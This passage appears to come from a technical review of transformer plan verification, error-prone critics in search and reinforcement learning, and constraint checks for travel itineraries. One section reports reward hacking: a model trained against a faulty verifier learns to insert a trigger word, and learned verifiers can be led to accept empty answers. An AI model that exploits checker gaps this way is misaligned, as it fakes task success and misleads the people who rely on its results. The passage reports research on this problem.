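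After "add red, remove red, add red", the count is 2 − 1 = 1, and red is present.

The general STRIPS version allows redundant actions. After "add red, add red, remove red", the count is again 2 − 1 = 1, but the bag contains no red because the second addition did nothing and the removal took red out. The two plans have the same totals but opposite outcomes, so the critic must find the last action that affected red to tell them apart.

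In the well-formed version, this second plan is invalid, which the critic can also detect from the count. The count is already 1 before the second "add red", so that action's precondition fails. Later counts may be wrong, but the critic can already reject the plan. Delete-free domains are even simpler, because a fact is true if it was true at the start or at least one action has added it.

Counting suits transformers because attention takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions. With equal weights, the average gives the share of earlier positions that add red, which the network can compare with the share that remove it. Finding the last change is harder because nearly all the weight has to fall on one position, no matter how many earlier actions add or remove red. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) isolated this difficulty in a task now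 known as the flip-flop, and reported that standard transformers fail to extrapolate on it. Sarrof and colleagues turn the flip-flop into a planning problem with one fact and three actions, which switch the fact on, switch it off, or do nothing. The actions have no preconditions, and the goal is for the fact to be on. A plan is valid exactly when its last action other than "do nothing" is "switch on".

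### Odd and even in Lights Out

Conditional effects can be even harder. Lights Out is a puzzle on a grid of lights, five by five in the paper. Pressing a light flips it and its direct neighbours, and the goal is to turn every light off. A light that is initially off ends up on if it was flipped an odd number of times, and off otherwise. Neither the last press alone nor a rough count is enough to determine its final state, because one flip more or less reverses the result.

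The researchers prove that checking Lights Out plans is at least as hard as the *parity* problem, which is deciding whether a count is odd or even. They turn any string of a's and b's into a plan. Each b becomes two presses of the same light, which cancel out. Each a becomes one press on each of two lights with different effects, which changes the board, and a second a undoes the change. If every light is off at the start, the plan is valid exactly when the string has an even number of a's. A network that could verify Lights Out plans of any length could therefore solve parity for strings of any length.

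### What the theorems state

The proofs use C-RASP, a small programming language that describes what a transformer can compute by counting. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions where some condition holds, and add, subtract and compare the results. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a task has a C-RASP program, then under an idealised model of training, transformers learn to solve it on inputs longer than those they were trained on. The paper also proves that neither the flip-flop nor parity has such a program.

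Sarrof and colleagues show how to write a C-RASP program that checks plans over a fixed set of objects in any delete-free or well-formed domain. The program keeps two counts for every fact, marks each action whose preconditions don't hold just before it, and accepts the plan if no action is marked and every goal fact holds at the end. It makes the same checks as VAL's loop, but for all steps in parallel. Sarrof and colleagues also show that some STRIPS domains, and some domains with conditional effects, have no C-RASP program.

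That program needs separate lines for every possible action on every object, so it fails when a longer plan introduces more objects. C\*-RASP, the paper's extension, adds an operation that checks whether names match, whatever the names are. To check a precondition of "pick up ball 7 in room 2", the program searches the initial state for a fact with the same ball and the same room. With this addition, the theorem also holds for a growing set of objects. All delete-free and well-formed domains have a program, and some domains of the other two kinds have none.

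The negative result applies only to some domains that allow redundant actions, so others might still be learnable. The proofs also depend on plans that can switch the same thing on and off any number of times. A planner that looks for short plans would not produce many of those.

The positive result depends on an idealised learning procedure, which chooses the simplest transformer, by a particular measure of complexity, that gives the right answer on every input up to half the target length. The theorem guarantees that this choice is correct from some length onward, but does not give that length. Real training adjusts a network gradually on a sample of inputs, with no guarantee of finding the simplest solution.

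### The experiment

The researchers trained eight-layer networks with the GPT-2 architecture, a separate one for each version of each domain. The training plans had 11 to 100 actions, and the long test plans had 101 to 200. Half the plans were valid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

In Heavy Grippers, a robot carries balls between rooms. Lifting a heavy ball drains its battery, and moving recharges it. The researchers tested a well-formed version and a delete-free one. Colors had the two versions described above. In both domains, longer plans usually came with more objects, so the researchers also ran tests that held one of the two constant. The results for Colors were:

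| Actions | Objects | Well-formed | General STRIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 99.98% | 80.2% |
| 100 | 14 | 99.98% | 71.7% |
| 100 | 15 | 99.5% | 66.6% |
| 141–160 | 15 | 99.9% | 67.1% |
| 161–180 | 15 | 99.8% | 67.0% |
| 181–200 | 15 | 99.3% | 63.5% |

Both networks were almost perfect on plans of the training length with the usual number of objects, so the difference appears only outside the training range. Most of the decline in this table comes from the number of objects. At 15 objects the STRIPS network was down to 66.6%, and doubling the plan length lowered that by only about three more points. The procedure for generating the data gave a training plan of 100 actions about ten objects, so all six rows go beyond what the networks had seen. The researchers conclude that performance falls with either kind of growth, but there is little evidence on length alone. One possible explanation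 for the effect of object count is that with more combinations of bag and colour, the last action on any one of them tends to be further back.

In Heavy Grippers, the well-formed network made no mistakes in five of six such tests. In the other, with 140 objects and 180 to 199 actions, it scored 98.1%. The delete-free network scored only 90.1% there, although the theory covers delete-free domains equally well.

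The contrast was sharpest in Lights Out, where the network generalised perfectly on the well-formed version, described below, but stayed at chance on the version with conditional effects, even for plans of the lengths it had trained on. This failure fits the theory but hardly tests it, since the theory concerns performance beyond the training lengths. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, saw the same failure with plain parity on eight-bit strings, where small transformers got only 50% to 59% of their own training examples right. They suspect that training fails to find a solution, whether or not one exists.

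The tests were also easier than checking real plans, because a network could have scored 100% by tracking the state, testing the goal and checking the preconditions of only the final action. In Colors and Lights Out, every invalid plan could be carried out but missed the goal. Only Heavy Grippers included plans with an impossible action, and that action always came last. In the language-model plans that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues examined, however, violated preconditions were the most common fault, and they can occur anywhere in a plan.

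Two other choices may have helped the networks. The researchers picked the version of each network that did best on a set of validation plans, some of which were long. They also drew object names from a fixed pool, so the long plans had more objects but no unfamiliar names.

### A solution that exists and one that training finds

An earlier result appears to contradict the negative theorem. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can check the preconditions in action sequences of any length, for any STRIPS domain with a fixed set of objects. The transformer has one attention head (a unit that draws information from earlier in the sequence) for each fact. When an action requires that fact to be true, the head finds the most recent earlier action that affected it. If that earlier action made the fact false,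 the current action is impossible.

The two results are compatible because this transformer uses a different kind of attention, and because the proof shows only that suitable settings exist. Sarrof and colleagues ask what ordinary training would find. To pick out the most recent relevant action, Núñez-Molina and colleagues use *stick-breaking attention*. If $S(i,j)$, between 0 and 1, measures how relevant action $j$ is to action $i$, then $j$ receives the weight

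$$S(i,j)\prod_{k=j+1}^{i-1}\bigl(1-S(i,k)\bigr).$$

Every relevant action after $j$ reduces the weight of $j$. In "add red, add red, remove red", all three actions have relevance 1 to a later action that needs red. The removal gets weight 1, and both additions get 0.

They also trained multi-layer transformers with stick-breaking attention and compared them with standard transformers in five domains. In four domains, the training sequences had at most 50 actions and the test sequences up to 200. In the fifth, a maze, the limits were 200 and 400. A sequence counted as correct only if the network was right about every action in it. On the long sequences, networks with stick-breaking attention scored between 96% and 99.9%, and standard ones between 24% and 58%.

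The standard networks did worse than expected from the counting theory. Sarrof and colleagues classify Ferry, where a boat carries cars between ports, as well-formed, but the two standard networks judged only 26% and 53% of the long Ferry sequences correctly. Strict scoring explains part of this gap. The networks also used two position encodings outside the theory, which covers only transformers that learn a separate vector for each position or receive no position information. Altabaa and colleagues found that whether a small transformer generalises to longer inputs depends strongly on the position encoding, and that no encoding worked for every task.

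Núñez-Molina and colleagues also used the trained networks to predict which facts held after each step of the short training sequences, then worked out the actions' preconditions and effects from those predictions. Even with rules extracted from the standard networks, a conventional planner solved 98% to 100% of the test problems. A network that was unreliable on long sequences could therefore still supply the rules for a checker that works on plans of any length.

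### Why rewriting a domain can help

The well-formed version of Lights Out replaces the single "press" action with one action for every combination of states that the affected lights can have. Pressing a corner light affects three lights, which can be on or off in eight combinations, so it becomes eight actions. Pressing an edge light becomes 16 actions and pressing an inner light becomes 32, for a total of 4 × 8 + 12 × 16 + 9 × 32 = 512. Each action's definition lists the lights it turns on and the lights it turns off. Any one light alternates between being turned on and being turned off, so the critic can count these events without having to determine whether a number is odd or even.

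The game is the same, but the plan now contains information that the critic would otherwise have to work out. A planner that writes plans in this form must track the state of the neighbouring lights at every press. If the plans already exist in the ordinary form, a program can convert them by stepping through each plan and recording the state, but that program does most of what a rule checker does. A rule checker can check the original version at any length by storing one value per light and flipping the values that each press affects.

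Rewriting can also change which plans are valid. The well-formed version of Colors rejects a plan that adds red twice in a row, even though the second addition would be harmless. Splitting "add red" into one action for bags without red and another, with no effects, for bags that already have it would avoid this. As in Lights Out, the planner would then have to determine which action applies.

The same idea appears in work on written-out reasoning. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, show that such reasoning has its own length limits when the vocabulary is fixed. Part of their remedy is to have the model record a value only when it changes, so the current value can be recovered by counting.

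### How far the result reaches

C-RASP has also predicted length generalisation well in other tests. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, tested it on 125 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. The valid plans for any single STRIPS problem form such a set. They trained GPT-2 models on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for languages with a C-RASP program and fell sharply for the rest, though these figures are for the best of several training runs per language. The paper also provides an algorithm that decides whether a regular language has such a program. In principle one could apply it to a planning problem before training a critic, but most problems have too many states for this to be practical.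 *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports the same pattern on a smaller scale, with transformers succeeding on counting and majority tasks and failing on parity.

Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories on a common set of tasks, and their findings are more mixed. C-RASP correctly predicted 13 of 16 length-generalisation results, more than any other theory. One of its three errors underestimated what transformers can learn: small transformers learned to find an earlier occurrence of a symbol and report what followed it, which C-RASP cannot express. The other two errors were overestimates, which matter more here. C-RASP predicts that networks can learn to check brackets nested to a limited depth, a task that resembles the alternation in well-formed domains, but the trained networks failed on longer strings.

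These results don't directly apply to large language models that reason before they answer. Sarrof and colleagues exclude written reasoning from their theory, and their networks were small and trained on a single domain. In tests by Altabaa and colleagues, large models without reasoning failed on most tasks as inputs grew, including some that small trained networks could do. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most tasks up to the largest size tested, 128.

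To see how common well-formed domains are, Sarrof and colleagues manually checked the ten domains from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. For seven of the ten, the official problem generator can produce only well-formed problems. A domain's rules alone may not guarantee this. In Ferry, for instance, the rule for boarding does not require that the car be off the boat. Boarding always changes the state only because the generator starts every car at a port. Ten competition domains are a small sample, and experts wrote them with care, whereas everyday software has many redundant actions, such as saving a file twice.

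Satellite was one of the domains that failed the check, because a satellite may take the same picture again. But no action in Satellite deletes a picture, so to determine whether a picture exists, a critic only needs to know whether the satellite has taken it at least once.

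## Searching and training with a critic that makes mistakes

Even a critic that handles long plans well is sometimes wrong, and how much harm its errors do depends on how the system uses its verdicts. In the simplest design, a planner proposes plans until the critic accepts one. The reliability of the accepted plan then depends on both the planner and the critic.

### The chance that an accepted plan is valid

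Let $p$ be the share of proposals that are valid, $t$ the share of valid plans that the critic accepts, and $f$ the share of invalid plans that it accepts (the false acceptance rate). The false rejection rate is $1-t$. Assume that attempts are independent, meaning that every proposal has the same chance of being valid regardless of earlier rounds, and the critic's chance of accepting a plan depends only on whether the plan is valid.

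Of all proposals, a share $pt$ are valid and pass the critic, and a share $(1-p)f$ are invalid and pass anyway. The chance that an accepted plan is valid is therefore

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

The loop stops at the first plan the critic accepts. If the rounds are independent, a plan accepted in round 50 is as likely to be correct as one accepted in round 1. Raising the limit on rounds therefore means fewer runs end without an accepted plan, but it doesn't improve the plans that are accepted.

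The average number of attempts, with no limit on rounds, is 1 divided by the denominator. Some cases:

| $p$ | $t$ | $f$ | Chance that an accepted plan is valid | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.18) = 0.67 | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.018) = 0.95 | 2.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0285) = 0.61 | 13.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 22.2 |
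| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 44.4 |

An error rate that is harmless on easy problems can be serious on hard ones, because the share of accepted plans that are valid also depends on how often the planner is right. The second and third rows have the same critic, but 95% of the accepted plans are valid when the planner is right 40% of the time, and only 61% are when it is right 5% of the time. In both rows, the critic multiplies the odds that a plan is valid by $t/f = 30$, which raises them from 2:3 to 20:1 with the better planner and from 1:19 to 30:19 with the worse one.

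When $f = 0$, the formula gives 1 for any planner that ever produces a valid plan, and false rejections only add time. Halving $t$ in the last row doubles the number of attempts. When $f$ is above zero, false rejections also make an accepted plan less likely to be valid, because the planner makes more attempts and the critic may accept an invalid one. If $t$ falls from 0.9 to 0.45 in the second row, the chance that an accepted plan is valid falls from 0.95 to 0.91.

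### Problems of unequal difficulty

The independence assumption usually makes the formula overestimate the share of accepted plans that are valid. Stechly and colleagues' counts for GPT-4 on Blocksworld give $t = 0.845$ and $f = 0.186$. With a planner that is right 40% of the time, the formula predicts that 75% of accepted plans are valid. The actual figure was 59% in the self-criticism loop that solved 55 problems, compared with 88 solved using VAL. The two experiments used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely cause is that some problems are harder than others.

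*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies this effect in programming. Its critic is a small set of unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs. A much larger set of tests shows which accepted programs are correct. The paper also includes a simple model in which tasks are either easy or hard. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.87 per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a success rate of 0.13. The critic accepts every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones.

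On these numbers, 84% of the programs accepted in the first round are correct. That round finishes most of the easy tasks, so the second consists mainly of hard ones, and only 58% of the programs accepted there are correct. In the third round, this falls to 42%. If the loop always continues until a program passes, 72% of all accepted programs are correct. Using the average success rate in the formula would give 84%.

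More attempts can therefore do harm when a wrong answer has serious consequences. Stroebl and colleagues found that when accepting an incorrect program did four times as much harm as accepting a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even without counting the computation used. Weaker models also wrote more of the incorrect programs that passed, and some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they had.

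The critic's verdicts were not independent either. Most of the false acceptances came from tasks with poor tests. If no test checks how a program handles decimal numbers, every program that mishandles only them passes in every round. Similarly, a rule-based plan checker that lacks a constraint would keep accepting plans that violate only that constraint.

### Using a critic to steer a search

A critic can also guide the planner before a plan is complete. In *tree search*, a system proposes several possible next steps, scores them, and extends the most promising. The critic's accuracy matters more here, since a wrong score early on can send the whole search in the wrong direction.

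An early measurement of how good the critic has to be came from Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*. Despite the title, their tasks were not classical planning. One was to turn questions into database queries in the language SQL, using the collections Spider and Bird, and the other was to solve grade-school maths problems from GSM8K by writing short Python programs. CodeLlama-13B wrote the programs, and the researchers compared three ways of using a critic:

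- *Re-ranking* samples a few complete programs and returns the one with the highest score.
- *Iterative correction* revises a complete program for up to ten rounds.
- *Tree search* builds the program one clause or line at a time. To score a step, it completes the program from there and scores the result.

One study first used simulated critics of known accuracy to compare tree search, re-ranking and iterative correction. Each critic computed a score from the correct answer, returned it with a set probability, and otherwise returned the reverse. Tree search did worse than the other two methods when this probability was 0.8 or lower. At 0.9 its results improved sharply and it began to outperform them. Iterative correction was mostly no better than re-ranking until the critic was perfect. Tree search was 10 to 20 times slower than either of the other methods.

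The researchers then tested real critics on pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong, and counted how often the critics gave the correct one the higher score. Random guessing would pick the correct program 50% of the time.

| Critic | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, prompted | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 69.7% | 62.1% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
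| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| CodeLlama-13B, prompted, plus execution | 83.6% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned, plus execution | 88.5% | 85.1% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted, plus execution | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

"Plus execution" means that the system ran each program first. A program that failed to run got a score of zero, and otherwise the critic saw the output. Giving failed programs a zero is a plain rule, and it accounts for most of the improvement on the database tasks. It raised the prompted CodeLlama-13B from 58.2% to 78.7% on Spider, and seeing the output added another five points. The researchers examined 50 of this critic's mistakes on Bird, and in half of them it had preferred a query that could not run.

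On Spider, CodeLlama-13B answered 62.3% of the questions correctly with a single attempt and no critic. Re-ranking with the fine-tuned critic lowered accuracy to 61.5%. Adding execution to the critic raised it to 70.3%, close to the 71.0% that re-ranking reached with perfect scores. Tree search reached 76.2% with perfect scores, but only 67.5% with the improved critic.

GPT-3.5 Turbo with execution scored 90.0% on the Spider pairs, which seems to meet the threshold from the simulation, but tree search with this critic still did slightly worse than re-ranking. The score and the threshold measure different things, so the comparison is loose. The simulated errors were random, whereas a real critic tends to give high scores to particular kinds of wrong program, and a longer search is more likely to find one. Chen and colleagues examined 37 Spider questions that, with their best critic, re-ranking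 got right and iterative correction got wrong. In 15 of them, iterative correction had already found a correct query but replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

These models are now very old, and the 90% figure comes from one set of tasks and one form of tree search. The general point has held up better. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of later work, concludes that search helps most where a program can reliably check the final answer, as in mathematics and coding, where gains of 10% to 40% over a single attempt are common.

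### Critics that score each step

Most critics that score individual steps were trained on mathematics, where a step is either right or wrong. An agent, a model that acts in an environment, often takes steps that are neither. For example, clicking the wrong link in an online shop is a poor move, but the agent can undo it with the back button.

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, therefore trained a critic to estimate how likely the agent is to succeed after each step. If $M_i$ is the critic's score for step $i$ and $\hat Q_i$ is an estimate of the true chance of success, training minimises the average of

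$$\tfrac{1}{2}(M_i-\hat Q_i)^2+\beta\bigl[(M_i-M_{i-1})-(\hat Q_i-\hat Q_{i-1})\bigr]^2.$$

The first term rewards accurate scores, and the second rewards accurate changes in score from one step to the next, so that the critic learns which steps make progress. $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms and was 1 in the experiments. The estimates $\hat Q_i$ combine the final results of recorded runs with the critic's own current predictions, so nobody has to label steps by hand.

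One test was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a request. At each step, the search kept the best few partial runs and tried several next actions from each. The table compares the new critic with two simpler ones. The *outcome critic* learned only to predict whether a complete run succeeds. The *value critic* learned to score individual steps, using the final result of a run as the target score for each of its steps.

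| Agent and critic | 2 kept, 2 tried | 4 kept, 4 tried | 8 kept, 8 tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, outcome critic | 19.5% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, value critic | 30.0% | 50.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AgentPRM | 30.5% | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, outcome critic | 51.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, value critic | 50.5% | 59.0% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AgentPRM | 61.0% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

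Without a critic, the same agents succeeded 30.5% and 46.0% of the time after training on expert examples. With the outcome critic (top row), the small agent did worse as the search grew, and it succeeded only 8% of the time at the largest setting. Xi and colleagues suggest that false acceptances may explain such declines, because a wider search turns up more bad runs that the critic scores highly. With only 100 test requests, small differences in the table mean little, but the declines in the top row and the 3B agent's 20-point lead with AgentPRM are too large to dismiss.

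The experiments did not test whether the critic works in an environment it was not trained for. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), critics trained on agent steps often fail to carry over to other tasks.

Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, tested this kind of transfer on PDDL problems. They used a conventional planner to grade about a million single actions in eleven domains. An action scored 0 if it was impossible, 0.25 if it made the goal unreachable, 0.5 if the agent would have to backtrack, 0.75 if it was wasteful, and 1 if it belonged to a shortest plan. A program then translated the problems and actions into English. They trained critics on ten of the domains and kept the eleventh, Rooms, for testing.

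One existing critic, trained on mathematics, found the first error in 32.5% of faulty action sequences from the familiar domains and in 9.5% of those from Rooms. Further training on the planner's grades raised these figures to 99.1% and 83.1%. The retrained critic also passed 86.0% of the error-free sequences from the familiar domains and 98.9% of those from Rooms. Another critic trained on mathematics accepted almost everything, so it passed every error-free sequence in both sets but found only 0.8% of the errors in the familiar domains and none in Rooms.

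These give rough values of $t$ and $f$. A critic that points to the wrong step still rejects the plan, so $f$ is at most 0.009 in the familiar domains and 0.169 in Rooms. With $p = 0.4$, at least 98% of accepted plans would be valid in the familiar domains, but the drop on Rooms lowers that minimum to 80%. A rule checker given the PDDL would make no such mistakes in either. The better reason to train a critic this way is that some of the skill carries over to subjects without formal rules. For one model, adding the planning data to the usual maths data raised the average score for finding errors in biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic from 27.6 to 33.5 out of 100, which is still low.

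### Training a planner on VAL's verdicts

A critic can also help train the planner. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When a rule checker supplies the scores, the planner might in principle learn to follow the checker's rules and no longer need the checker.

In January 2026, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, tried this with VAL. They started with ordinary supervised training, in which Qwen3-1.7B learned to reproduce plans written by a conventional planner for ten competition domains. After one pass through these examples, they switched to rewards based on VAL's verdict. The model wrote three plans for each problem, and each plan earned:

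- 1.0 if it was valid
- 0.1 if it was well formed but missed the goal
- 0 if VAL could not read it or it failed for some other reason
- −0.1 if a precondition failed

On this scale, an unreadable plan scores higher than a readable one with an impossible step, although the readable one is usually closer to a solution.

On new problems from the ten familiar domains, 51.9% of the model's plans were valid before the switch to reinforcement learning. This rose to 80.1% after half a pass of reinforcement learning and was 78.1% after a full pass. Three passes of supervised training alone gave 82.9%. That comparison puts VAL's rewards at a slight disadvantage, because the model trained with them wrote its plans in a shortened format that proved harder to learn. With the same format, three supervised passes reached 72.2%.

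The averages also hide large differences between domains. The rewarded model did better than the 82.9% model in Satellite (34% against 16%) and much worse in Parking (14% against 56%). Belcamino and colleagues ran each version only once, with 100 test problems per domain.

Every version of the model scored 0% on 500 problems from two domains absent from training. Its plans were mostly well formed and seldom broke a precondition, but they looped without reaching the goal. The model had therefore learned something about obeying rules, which a checker tests at each step, but not how to reach an unfamiliar goal. Because the result comes from one small model and two new domains, it shows only that correct verdicts do not guarantee that a model will learn to reach such goals.

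Training on verdicts was also slow. One pass took about five times as long as a supervised pass because the system had to write, convert and validate several plans for every problem. However, this training needs no example plans after the first stage, which could matter in domains where plans are hard to find but easy to check.

PDDL-Instruct, the method of Verma and colleagues, uses more of VAL's output. In a first stage, the model studies correct and incorrect plans with explanations of why each action is or isn't possible. In the second, it writes plans as a chain of states and actions, VAL checks each link, and the researchers train the model on the result, for up to 15 rounds. During testing, the model gets no help from VAL. The figures for Llama-3-8B, with 100 problems per domain, were:

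| Training | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 28% | 1% | 11% |
| first stage only | 78% | 32% | 23% |
| both stages, VAL says only valid or invalid | 89% | 49% | 72% |
| both stages, VAL explains each error | 94% | 64% | 79% |

Explanations helped in all three domains, and most in Mystery Blocksworld. Putting them in GPT-4's prompt had made no visible difference there, so a model may need training before it can use them.

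Verma and colleagues describe the test domains as unseen, but they give one score per domain and do not compare familiar domains with unfamiliar ones, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the 0%. The method trains a model to check plans, but they measured only how well it writes them. They suggest keeping an external checker, since the best model still gets 6% of Blocksworld problems and 36% of the disguised ones wrong.

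VAL can provide rewards only if the task is already in PDDL. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) trains models to write the PDDL from a description in English. It counts a translation as a success when a conventional planner solves the resulting problem within 60 seconds, so a translation that omits half the goal would earn the same reward as a complete one.

### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

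Most verifiers used in training are less reliable than VAL. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of these verifiers' errors in *Checking the Checkers*. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a rule-based verifier compares the model's final answer with a stored one, so the error rates are only a rough guide to plan checking.

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for instance because "1/2" and "0.5" look different. In mathematics they accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, and at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. On general science questions they accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Language models used as verifiers tend to err by accepting wrong answers. On one set of maths problems, a rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2%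 of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. With $p = 0.4$, only 62% of the answers accepted by the language model would be correct.

There are exceptions among both learned and rule-based critics. One learned verifier accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Unit tests, which are rule-based, often accept faulty programs because they check too few cases.

A verifier that would be poor at picking plans may still be good enough for training. Let $r$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If errors are random, the average reward for an answer is

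$$f+(t-f)\,r.$$

The usual training method compares each answer with others to the same question, so the constant $f$ cancels out and the useful signal is proportional to $t-f$, while selection depends on the ratio $t/f$. If a verifier gives the wrong verdict 40% of the time, then $t = 0.6$ and $f = 0.4$, and with $p = 0.4$ half the plans it accepts are invalid. But in one of the studies, a Qwen model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. Other models can tolerate less error, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

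Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because a model can learn to produce whatever triggers them. In one controlled experiment, researchers made the verifier accept any answer that contained a particular word. The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. Learned verifiers can even be led to accept empty answers. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the number of errors matters less than whether the model can find and repeat them.

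This applies to rule checkers too, because a checker with a gap in its rules accepts the same kind of invalid plan every time. Under the faulty `unstack` rule from the Blocksworld example, a planner would earn the full reward for stacking block C on itself and could learn to prefer such plans.

A verifier's error rates can also change as the model it judges improves. In one study outside reinforcement learning, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. In the notation above, $f$ rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The review found no training studies of verifiers that judge an agent's actions, so it has no comparable measurements for agents.

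## Travel itineraries: a set of constraint functions

VAL can check a plan only with a PDDL description of the whole task, which travel requests rarely include. A request usually consists of a budget, some dates and a few wishes, each easy to test separately. Developers have therefore mostly checked itineraries with a set of small functions, one for each requirement, and rejected any itinerary that fails one.

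### The LLM-Modulo loop

The LLM-Modulo design, which Kambhampati and colleagues set out in 2024, uses the same loop as the Blocksworld experiments but with a set of critics, each of which checks for one kind of fault. If any critic finds a fault, a controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt and the model writes another plan. The loop ends when every critic accepts the plan or after a fixed number of rounds.

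Hard constraints are checked by rules, using a tool such as VAL, a simulator or a function that adds up costs. Learned critics may check soft constraints. A plan counts as a solution once it passes at least the hard-constraint checks, so any guarantee covers only those constraints.

Language models also convert each plan into a format the critics can read, and they can help draft the critics. People approve the rules once for each domain and help clarify each request. They don't prompt the model in each round, because that would take too much of their time and they might unwittingly lead it to the answer.

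Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional solver may be orders of magnitude more efficient than this loop on problems it can handle. They prefer critics because critics are easier to combine. A developer can add a visa rule by writing one more function, whereas a solver requires the entire problem to be written in a language it supports.

### One itinerary and seven checks

The usual test of this design is TravelPlanner, a benchmark that Jian Xie and colleagues released in 2024. It contains requests for trips of three to seven days, along with tables of flights, restaurants, attractions and accommodation. In the easier of its two modes, the relevant entries are in the prompt, so the model only has to write the itinerary. The plan must meet hard constraints from the request, such as the budget, and "commonsense" constraints that apply to every trip, such as not eating at the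 same restaurant twice. Ordinary code checks whether the plan meets each one.

One of the requests is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person, with a budget of $1,400. Suppose the traveller also wants a private room, some Indian food and no driving. The itinerary and prices below are fictional, though some of the names come from the benchmark. A dash means no entry is needed.

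| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Washington to Myrtle Beach | Myrtle Beach | Myrtle Beach to Washington |
| Transport | flight, $180 | - | flight, $200 |
| Breakfast | - | Pier Cafe, $20 | - |
| Lunch | Exotic India, $30 | Twigly, $40 | - |
| Dinner | Twigly, $40 | - | - |
| Attraction | SkyWheel | WonderWorks | - |
| Accommodation | shared room, $300 | shared room, $300 | - |

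Two of the checks might look like this in simplified form. (The pseudocode is illustrative and is not the benchmark's own code.)

```
function check_restaurants(plan):
    seen = empty set
    for each day in plan:
        for each meal in (day.breakfast, day.lunch, day.dinner):
            if meal is "-": continue
            if meal is in seen: return "Repeated restaurant: " + meal
            add meal to seen
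    return OK

function check_budget(plan, request, tables):
    total = 0
    for each day in plan:
        total += transport_cost(day, request.people, tables)
        for each meal in (day.breakfast, day.lunch, day.dinner):
            if meal is not "-":
                total += tables.price(meal) * request.people
        if day.accommodation is not "-":
            room = tables.room(day.accommodation)
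            total += room.price * round_up(request.people / room.max_occupancy)
    if total > request.budget: return "Over budget: " + total
    return OK
```

Even code this short can contain an easily missed error. If the line for accommodation multiplied the price by the number of people, the function would still be right for people travelling alone, but it would reject affordable trips for couples who share a room.

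The format check must run first because the other functions cannot parse a malformed plan. The model wrote the second plan in response to the problems found in the first round of checks. This plan switches to a private room at $420 a night, replaces the second meal at Twigly with a $50 lunch elsewhere, and adds a $60 dinner on day 2.

| Check | Requirement | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|---|
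| Format | the plan parses and every day has all its fields | pass | pass |
| Complete information | a full day in one city has no gaps in its meals | fail: no dinner on day 2 | pass |
| Repeated restaurants | no restaurant appears twice | fail: Twigly | pass |
| Room type | the room is private | fail: shared room | pass |
| Cuisine | at least one meal is Indian | pass | pass |
| Transport | the traveller never has to drive | pass | pass |
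| Budget | the total is at most $1,400 | pass: $1,110 | fail: $1,420 |

The model fixed all three faults but introduced a new one. A $35 dinner on day 2 would bring the total down to $1,395, and the third plan would pass.

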